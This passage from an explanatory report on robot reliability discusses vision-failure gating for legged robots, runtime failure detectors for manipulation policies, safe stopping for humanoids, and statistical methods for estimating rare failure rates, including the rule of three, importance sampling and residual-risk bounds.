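Another small network acts as a gate. It takes the variances, the 64 estimates and a summary of the robot's proprioception, and outputs a score from 0 (unreliable) to 1 (reliable). The gate closes when the score drops below 0.5 and reopens only when it reaches 0.8. With a single threshold of 0.5, a score wavering between 0.45 and 0.55 could switch the robot's behaviour back and forth many times a second. While the gate is closed, the policy receives zeros in place of the estimates, just as the teacher did. Fading the estimates out would give the policy inputs it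 never trained on.

The main test in simulation corrupted the depth images heavily. The table shows success rates over 100 episodes per terrain.

| Training | Rough flat ground | Uphill | Downhill | Upstairs | Downstairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher never walks blind | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher walks blind, student has no variance or gate | 96% | 79% | 84% | 73% | 91% |
| PROOF | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

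Most of the gain came from learning a blind gait. Without a gate, students trained by a teacher with this gait succeeded in 85% of episodes on average. The full system, which included the gate, reached 99%, reducing failures from 77 to 6 in 500 episodes.

These corruptions were stronger versions of the ones in training. When Wang and colleagues tried stripes and ellipses, which were not in the gate's training, its score fell below 0.5 on 76% of corrupted steps, compared with 97% for familiar corruptions. On clean images the score fell below 0.5 on only 0.4% of steps. Such a false alarm matters little on level ground, where the robot briefly walks without vision, but it could matter in the middle of a jump.

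On the real robot, they covered the lens, shone a torch into it, waved a mirror in front of it and degraded the images in software. The robot succeeded in 173 of 180 trials. All seven failures were on stairs, five of them with simulated motion blur. This is good evidence that a robot dog can manage without its depth camera on ordinary ground, although the hardware trials with corrupted images didn't include either baseline.

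The damp patch in the kitchen would defeat this system in a different way. A depth camera can correctly measure a damp tile as flat, so the variance stays low, the gate stays open and the robot keeps walking at full speed. If the water causes glare, as it can on shiny floors, the gate may close, but the blind gait isn't designed specifically for slippery floors. It follows the same speed command, and it was trained on friction coefficients (μ) drawn from 0.2 to 1.5, with only about 4% below 0.25.

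### Detecting failures in object handling

Until it drops something, a robot arm has more time to react than a slipping foot. In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) developed a detector called STAC that measures inconsistency between successive plans. A policy may choose at random between two good routes round an obstacle, so two single plans could differ even when the policy is working properly. STAC therefore samples many plans at each step, compares their distribution with the previous step's over the movements they share, and adds up the differences during the run.

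In one simulated test, two mobile robots had to close a box whose size was outside the training range, and they succeeded 41% of the time. The statistical detectors' thresholds came from the 95th percentile of 50 successful runs in normal conditions.

| Signal | Failures detected | False alarms on successful runs | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of the planned actions | 40% | 0% | 17.1 s |
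| Variance of the planned actions | 28% | 0% | 17.3 s |
| Distance of the policy's visual features from normal runs | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| Inconsistency between plans (STAC) | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| GPT-4o watching the video | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |

The distance score flagged every run, including the successes. The boxes were unfamiliar, but the policy could handle many of them. A household robot with this detector would stop in every new kitchen, even those where it could do its job.

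The times are measured from the start of a run, so they don't show how much warning the robot had. Agia describes the system as a way to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them.

STAC does badly when a policy is confidently wrong, for example when it steadily puts an object in the wrong place. In tests dominated by such failures, it detected only 44% of them. Adding a vision-language model that watches the video raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is tolerable when a robot has stalled but too slow to stop it from dropping a cup.

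On a real robot pushing a chair, the combination detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, and the threshold came from just ten normal runs.

Sampling many plans is too slow for real-time control with the VLA models that Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) tested in *VLA-FAIL*. Their detector compares only the plans the model already produces and smooths the result over time. It also measures how far the model's internal features are from those in its training data. Together, the checks add about one millisecond to the 77 milliseconds π0.5 takes to plan. On six real tasks with π0.5, the detector scored between 0.63 and 0.96 on a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. It can miss failures in which both the features and the plans look normal, such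 as when a robot stops or does not follow its instruction.

Other detectors learn from examples of failure. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, point out that earlier training methods label every moment of a failed run as failure, even the normal part at the start. They labelled the onset of failure by hand in a small share of the training runs. On unfamiliar tasks, the better of their two detectors scored a failing moment higher than a normal one about 91% of the time for π0 but only 67% for OpenVLA. Guessing would give 50%. At the threshold with the best accuracy, alarms came before the failure began, on average. π0 tended to repeat a failed grasp, while OpenVLA often froze, so a detector tuned to one model may work poorly on another.

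Podolinsky and colleagues trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on what comes before a failure. They counted a detection only if the alarm came by the time the failure began. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%, VLA-TuG caught 39% of failures in time on unfamiliar simulated skills, compared with 30% for the strongest earlier learned detector. On unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, it caught 26% and the earlier detector 25%. Even with this generous allowance for false alarms, about three-quarters of the real robot's failures began before any warning.

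How early the warning comes also matters. In one of the simulated benchmarks, VLA-TuG updates its score every 0.4 seconds, when the policy produces a new chunk of actions. A dropped cup falls 78 cm in that time, about the height of a table.

A wet cup is hard for all of these detectors to catch. VLA-TuG reads internal features that come from the camera images and the instruction. If the cup looks dry, those features are the same as for a dry cup until the cup moves. The policy's plans also stay consistent, because its input is the same as in the dry case. A touch sensor that registers the first millimetres of slip would give an earlier warning.

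### Why a biped can't simply stop

Stopping is usually a good fallback for an arm bolted to a bench, because the emergency button cuts the power, the arm halts, and someone can inspect it. But a biped needs power to stay upright. In the balance model used earlier, a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second has to put a foot 23 cm ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest. If its joints freeze before that step, it topples over the foot it is standing on.

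In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) define an emergency stop as a movement in which a fallback controller brings the robot to a stable standing pose. To find out which states this works from, they took states from a Unitree G1 humanoid's normal work, ran the stop from each one in simulation and recorded whether the robot fell or hit anything. They then trained a network to predict the outcome, so that the robot could stop before it reached a state from which it could not stop safely.

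On five new runs with the real robot, the network detected 94% of the states from which stopping was unsafe, but wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones. In simulation, its strictest setting detected 99.4% of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 38% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% meets SIL 2, an industrial safety standard. That seems generous, because the detection rate was lower on the real robot and the unsafe labels came from the simulator.

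Most of the unsafe stops in this study were collisions of the upper body while the legs stood still, so the study shows little about stopping in mid-stride on a wet floor. It does suggest that a change in friction can make the network miss more unsafe states. When the researchers raised friction in the simulator, the share of unsafe states the network recognised fell from 89% to 75%, because the feet gripped harder and the sudden stop tipped the robot over. Lowering friction reduced the share only to 87%.

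Moving to the standing pose can also be risky. *Knowing Their Limits*, from CMU's Robotics Institute, lists people nearby, a slippery or uneven floor and an object in the robot's hands as reasons. In the study's neutral pose, the arms hang at the sides, so a robot carrying tea would spill it.

The other options depend on how much time the robot has left. If a camera gives it two seconds' warning, it can shorten its steps and slow down. This is the best fallback for the damp patch, and the only one of these options that lets the robot still deliver the tea.

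A wider stance makes it harder to tip the robot sideways, but it can make the feet slide apart on a slick floor. If each leg is 80 cm long and carries its load like a simple strut, feet 30 cm apart need a coefficient of friction (μ) of about 0.19 to keep from sliding. At 60 cm apart, they need 0.40. On a wet tile with a μ of 0.15, they would slide in either stance.

Once the robot can't get a foot to where it needs to be, it can only control how it falls. Bending the knees helps because the energy of the fall is proportional to the height of the centre of mass. Lowering a 40 kg robot's centre of mass from 80 to 40 cm before the body tips cuts that energy from about 310 joules to 160. The robot should also turn away from anyone nearby, but if it is carrying hot tea, there may be no safe direction to fall.

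Human help is too slow for any of this, while it works when the robot is already stable but stuck, for example when it is standing in front of a mat it has failed to cross or holding a cup it can't identify.

### Remembering individual failures

Ideally, a robot should not repeat a failure. Retraining is a clumsy way to prevent this, because one recording has little effect and any change alters weights that every other skill also uses. *Teach and Grow* keeps the model's weights fixed and records each failure as text. Each record contains the task, the circumstances, the skill in use, the outcome, the diagnosis and any repair that worked, with links to the evidence. When a similar task comes up, an AI agent (GPT-6 Astra in this system) retrieves the relevant records and uses them to plan.

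Written records are most useful in the long tail. In the earlier calculation, collecting enough examples of dropped greasy cups for retraining took 100,000 robot-hours, while a written record can help after the first drop. A person can also read the record, correct a wrong diagnosis in it, or delete it, none of which is practical with a weight in a neural network. Robots could share records too, if each robot checks them in its own surroundings.

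The system scores 92.4% on average across the changes in LIBERO-Plus, higher than any of the models compared earlier. That score reflects the agent, its tools and its stored skills combined, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the failure records. A small experiment varied the number of stored skills. The robot solved none of six test cases with six skills and four of them with eight (p ≈ 0.06 by Fisher's exact test). But the added skills were taught by demonstration, so the experiment didn't test the memory of failures.

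Explicit memory is slow because the agent has to observe, retrieve and reason between the stages of a task. It can change how the robot approaches the sink, but it is too slow to correct a foot that is already sliding. *Teach and Grow* proposes later training a fast policy on verified behaviour, which would bring back some of the retraining.

The more basic problem is retrieving the right record. A robot that can't detect damp tile won't know when to use a record about taking short steps on it. Recording the location may work better, because the robot only needs to know where it is to use a note such as "slipped twice beside the sink." This doesn't help with a greasy cup, which could turn up anywhere.

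As with alarms, a small error rate for each memory adds up when a robot stores many of them. Suppose a robot has collected 500 cautionary records, and each wrongly seems relevant on 1% of trips, independently of the others. At least one record would then make the robot cautious by mistake on more than 99% of trips.

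## Testing for failures that are rare

A robot that falls on average once in every fifty kitchen crossings has about a 13% chance of making a hundred crossings without a fall. Ordinary testing is therefore a slow way to find out whether a robot is ready for a household. Engineers can speed it up by staging hazards more often than they occur in use, or by searching for failures in simulation. But to estimate the failure rate in homes from these results, they need to know how common the hazards are there.

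### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails on a share p of trials and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

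Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the number of failure-free trials needed for several failure rates, and the testing time if each trial takes two minutes.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

A thousand hours is six weeks of testing day and night. If the robot fails once, the requirement for the last row rises to about 47,000 trials. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, can also fail the test, because it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials.

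The approximation is poor with very few trials, so it is better to solve the exact equation. Dai and colleagues recorded five successes in five trials on oiled plastic. The lower bound s on the true success rate is then the solution to s^5 = 0.05, which is about 55%. Twenty successes in twenty trials would raise the bound to 86%. *Physical AI* gives 83.2% for the same result because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

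Approximate margins of error also mislead when success rates are high. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, runs ten episodes per task and gives a margin of about plus or minus 19 percentage points when success is near 90%, which would put the upper limit at an impossible 109%. For nine successes in ten episodes, the exact interval is about 55% to 99.7%.

Comparing two policies also takes many trials. Researchers need about 356 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, according to *Physical AI*. A similar calculation gives about 47,000 trials per policy for failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. Few studies run nearly that many trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, repeats a warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical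 noise". It also notes that RoboArena, which compares policies over thousands of runs at seven institutions, reports no confidence intervals.

### Clean trials on the wrong floors

These bounds hold only for the conditions that the trials sampled. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes this explicit by defining its confidence intervals over a stated distribution of environments. Suppose a company's robot completes 30,000 trips without falling, all on dry floors. This shows that it falls on fewer than 1 in 10,000 dry trips. If 1% of household trips cross a damp floor and the robot falls on every one of them, its overall failure rate is at least 1%, a hundred times the bound.

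The trials must also be independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which computes exact bounds for policies in simulation, resets the simulator before every episode and draws a new starting state and new noise. This is harder with hardware, where trials often share a set-up, an operator or a long continuous run.

Suppose the robot makes the 30,000 trips in 100 kitchens, 300 in each, and that some kitchens have a floor on which it fails every time. The effective sample size is then 100. If none of the 100 kitchens has such a floor, up to 3% of all kitchens could still have one, however many trips the robot makes in each kitchen tested.

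Simulated trials are cheap, so *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* asks whether a large number of them can supplement a few real ones. One standard approach is to run some trials both ways and use the differences as a correction:

real failure rate ≈ average over all simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) over paired trials

This works well when failures are common enough to appear among the pairs. For rare failures, the rule of three applies to the correction too. If simulation and reality agree in all of 50 pairs, they could still disagree on up to about 6% of trips. That limit is far too loose for a robot that should fall on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips.

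### Staging hazards more often

Most trips across a dry floor reveal little about slipping. In accelerated testing, engineers draw hazardous conditions more often than they occur in use, then correct for having done so. The statistical method is importance sampling:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if trial i ends in a fall and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability of the trial's conditions in use, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the test. The likelihood ratio p/q gives less weight to a fall under conditions that are more common in the test than in use.

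Suppose 1% of household trips cross a damp floor, and the robot falls on 2% of those trips and never on dry floors. Its true failure rate is 1% × 2%, or 2 in 10,000. In an accelerated test, half of all trips cross a damp floor, so each fall gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

| In 10,000 trips | Ordinary test | Accelerated test |
|---|---|---|
| Damp floors | 100 | 5,000 |
| Expected falls | 2 | 100 |
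| Weight of each fall | 1 | 0.02 |
| Expected estimate | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Typical error in the estimate | 71% | 10% |

An ordinary test would need about 500,000 trips to match the accelerated one.

The saving applies only to hazards the engineer thought to stage. In this example the robot never falls on dry floors, but the tester doesn't know that. After 5,000 dry trips without a fall, the failure rate on dry floors could still plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, three times the rate the test was meant to measure. A test with no loose mats gives no information about mats, because weighting the results can't correct for a condition that never came up.

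### How often is the floor damp?

The formula also requires p, the true frequency of each hazard. If the floor is damp on 5% of trips instead of 1%, the robot in the example falls on 1 trip in 1,000. If it is damp on 0.1%, the robot falls on 1 in 50,000. The accelerated test produces the same 100 falls in either case, so more testing of the robot can't determine p.

Someone has to count damp floors to estimate how often robots encounter them. After 25 sightings, the estimate is typically off by about 20%. If the true frequency is 1%, that takes about 2,500 trips, far fewer than 500,000 test trips, and the count doesn't require any falls. For a hazard that occurs on only 1 trip in 10,000, though, 25 sightings would take about 250,000 trips. The robots' own logs would help only partly, since they would omit most of the damp floors that the robots crossed without slipping.

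How often a condition occurs can also depend on the robot. He and colleagues distinguish conditions that the robot influences from those it doesn't, such as the weather. A robot that spills tea makes floors damp, and a clumsier model does so more often, so a count of damp floors in homes without robots would be too low. For conditions that the robot influences, they suggest assuming a reasonable worst case.

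### Working up from near misses

A simulator offers another shortcut because it can restart from any moment. He and colleagues point to splitting and subset simulation, which break a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. Suppose one trip in ten includes a small slip, one small slip in ten becomes a large one, one large slip in ten leaves the robot badly off balance, and one in ten of those ends in a fall. The failure rate is

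1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000

An engineer can estimate each step from 1,000 runs, starting each new batch from states the previous one reached. In the ideal case, 4,000 runs give an estimate with a typical error of about 19%. Matching that accuracy with complete trips would take around 280,000 of them. Real savings are smaller, because many runs start from the same few states and so resemble each other.

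Near misses can also be used to estimate how often a robot will fall when no fall has occurred. If slips longer than 2 cm occur on 1 trip in 100 and slips longer than 4 cm on 1 in 1,000, a simple extrapolation puts slips longer than 6 cm at 1 in 10,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers more careful versions of this calculation. For cars, He and colleagues describe using the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, where zero means a crash. They warn that the theory's assumptions often fail in practice. They may fail for a slipping foot, because if the slide ends at the edge of a 5 cm patch, the trend may not continue to 6 cm.

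### Searching for failures

Perturbation benchmarks such as LIBERO-Plus test a fixed list of changes, while a search algorithm uses the result of each simulated run to choose the conditions for the next. Varying friction, walking speed, and the position and length of a slippery patch over 20 values each gives 160,000 combinations. Instead of running them all, the algorithm can start with a few hundred random runs, find those in which the robot came closest to falling, and try similar conditions. It needs a graded score, such as the robot's smallest margin of balance during each run, because a record of falls alone can't guide the search until the robot first falls.

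If the search has no limits, it will soon lower the friction to zero, where any robot falls. A more useful search looks for the most probable conditions that still cause a fall:

maximise p(x) among conditions x in which the robot falls

A fall at normal walking speed on a floor with a μ of 0.25 then ranks above a fall at a run on oiled glass. The ranking again depends on p, but a rough idea of which conditions are common may be enough to decide what to fix first.

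A search finds failures but doesn't measure how often they occur. A hundred falls from one search may all be versions of the same mistake, and a search that finds none may have started in the wrong place. Failures can also come from faults in the simulator, such as the contact setting that made plates slip in *BiGym 2.0*, and may not occur in real kitchens. Engineers therefore need to reproduce the important ones on hardware. The search is still worth running, because one confirmed failure is enough to show that a policy needs work.

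Checking robots that rely on cameras can take even less effort. Engineers can edit images from successful runs to dim the lights or change the tablecloth, then pass them to the policy without moving the robot. If the policy's internal features or planned movements shift far from their normal values, the edited condition is a candidate for a hardware test.

However, a large shift doesn't prove that the robot would fail, as the false alarms in Agia's box-closing test showed. Missed failures matter more for slippery surfaces. If the policy plans its usual grip for a cup edited to look wet, the check detects no problem, even though the robot would drop a wet cup with that grip. Edited images are therefore useful for ranking changes of light, colour and background, but nearly useless for changes in friction.

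### Bounding the residual risk

In the 2025 proposal from He and colleagues, these methods become parts of a single safety argument. They call it provable probabilistic safety. Its aim is to show that the residual risk, the average failure rate over everything the robot meets in use, is below a chosen threshold θ:

E[f(x)] < θ

The alternative is to prove that the robot is safe in every possible case. He and colleagues consider this unrealistic for robots with large learned models in varied surroundings, and note that nobody has done so for a self-driving car. Simulated testing alone is feasible but can understate the risk if the simulator is wrong.

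Their method splits the possible situations in two. Where the mathematics is manageable, engineers prove that no failure can occur. For all other situations they estimate the failure rate in simulation and add an allowance for each way in which the estimate could be wrong. The robot passes if

simulated failure rate + sampling error + error in the robot model + error in the environment model < θ

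Suppose θ is 10 falls per 100,000 trips. In simulation, 1% of trips cross damp floors and the robot falls on 0.4% of those. In real homes, 2% of trips cross damp floors and the robot falls on 0.6% of them.

| Term | Falls per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|
| Simulated failure rate | 4 |
| Sampling error | 1 |
| The real robot falls more often on damp floors | 2 |
| Real homes have more damp floors | 6 |
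| Total | 13 |

The simulated rate of 4 is well under the limit, but the total is over it, as it should be, since the true rate is 12. Sampling error is the easiest term to reduce. Reducing it to 1 in 100,000 takes about 1.5 million simulated trips, which a simulator running 4,096 robots at once can produce in fewer than 400 batches.

The other two allowances are much harder to obtain, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the real distribution of situations as irregular and high-dimensional, and suggest several ways to estimate how far the simulated distribution differs from it, but they have not carried out a full proof for any robot. An engineer has to know how common damp floors are in real homes to fill in the table's last allowance. The loose mat is harder still, because the allowance has to cover a hazard that the simulator doesn't contain. Any proof therefore depends on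 assumptions about the world that the robot's developers can't prove.

Another objection is that the average failure rate can be low even when the rate in some homes is high. A rate of 1 fall in 10,000 trips across 1,000 homes could mean that the robot falls on one trip in ten in a single home and never falls in the others. A maker could address this by setting a limit for each type of home, but this would require many more trials.

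Frey and colleagues describe certifying control policies for legged robots as an open problem, with a large gap between what the robots can do and what anyone can guarantee. One reason they give is that safe states are hard to define when the robot can't observe everything that matters. For a walking robot, that includes whether a tile is damp.

Someone also has to choose θ. He and colleagues cite one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft and one per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. Neither rate suits a humanoid carrying hot tea past a toddler. Research offers limited help so far. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer addressed standards.

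The proposal still improves on reporting a simulated success rate alone. Writing down an allowance for each source of error makes it obvious when a developer has no evidence for one of them.

### Records from working robots

With field records, testers don't have to estimate how often hazards occur, because robots at work meet them as often as they occur there. The most useful figures would be the distance or hours between falls for walking robots, and the number of attempts between human interventions for robots that handle objects. Robot makers publish very few of these figures.

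The best-known recent result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's new VLA model in November 2026. According to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), the humanoid Apollo 2 used the model on working lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sequenced containers, with a 96% success rate. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

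Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or the pace of the line. The missing trial count makes a large difference to what 96% means:

| Trials | Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | 79.6%–99.9% |
| 100 | 96 | 90.1%–98.9% |
| 1,000 | 960 | 94.6%–97.1% |

If a robot placed one bracket a minute, a 96% success rate would mean a failure about every 25 minutes. That failure rate is 400 times the threshold of one per 10,000 items, though a misplaced bracket usually only delays the line.

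The result is encouraging evidence of transfer. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, saw only a small drop in performance when the robot moved to the real line, after a few weeks of extra training. But taking a bracket from a known bin is a narrow task. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) lists results for the same model on more varied laboratory tasks. It closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, took a mug off its hook and set it down in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The previous model scored 0%, 29% and 0% on these tasks, so progress is fast, but none of the new rates is close to what a household would accept.

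Xiaomi's nut-inserting robot reached a 98% success rate, which still means one failure in 50. The laundry-folding company mentioned earlier does not report how often it intervenes.

There is even less data on how often walking robots fail. Robot dogs already do inspection work, which shows that customers find them useful but not how often they fall. Frey and colleagues note that some home deliveries combine autonomy with remote control, so a completed delivery may include human help. Miki and colleagues' 2.2 km mountain hike without a fall is one of the clearer results among published research trials. The rule of three also applies to distance, so no falls in 2.2 km gives an upper bound of 3/2.2, or about 1.4 falls per kilometre. The hike is therefore compatible with an average of one fall every 730 metres on similar ground.

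Company videos can't be used to limit a robot's failure rate this way, because the company can choose which run to publish. Figure's humanoid completed 61 actions in a row in its dishwasher demonstration, which would imply a failure rate of at most about 5% per action only if the run were a random sample.

### Sorting falls by cause

A count of falls says little about slippery floors unless someone also records the causes. Frey and colleagues list dancing, football and boxing among the uses of legged robots, and a fall during a boxing match is weak evidence about walking across a kitchen. A motor that cuts out or an operator who steers the robot off a step can also produce a fall that looks like a slip on video. Suppose a fleet logs 25 falls in 1,000 hours:

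| Cause (invented figures) | Falls |
|---|---|
| Slippery or moving surface | 5 |
| Motor, battery or sensor fault | 6 |
| Operator error | 4 |
| Stunt or demonstration | 3 |
| Unknown | 7 |

The fleet averages one fall every 40 hours and one surface-related fall every 83 to 200 hours, depending on how many of the falls with unknown causes were surface-related. Some falls have two causes, such as a worn sole on damp tile, so a log should record the state of the floor and the robot as well as the judged cause. It should also record each time a person caught the robot or took over, since a watchful operator can prevent every fall and leave the fall count at zero.

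Even a careful log covers only the places where the robot was allowed to go. If customers follow UBTECH's floor rules for the Walker S2, a year without a slip reflects how clean the floors were kept and is almost no evidence of how the robot would manage in a home.

Home fleets could fill this gap quickly. A thousand robots making ten trips a day would complete 30,000 trips in three days, in real homes with their own floors and mats. Because households would be part of the test, the maker would first need good evidence from trials with staged hazards. Any change to the policy would restart the count, but three days is short enough to repeat the test after every update. A three-day test in summer would still miss winter hazards, such as wet boots.
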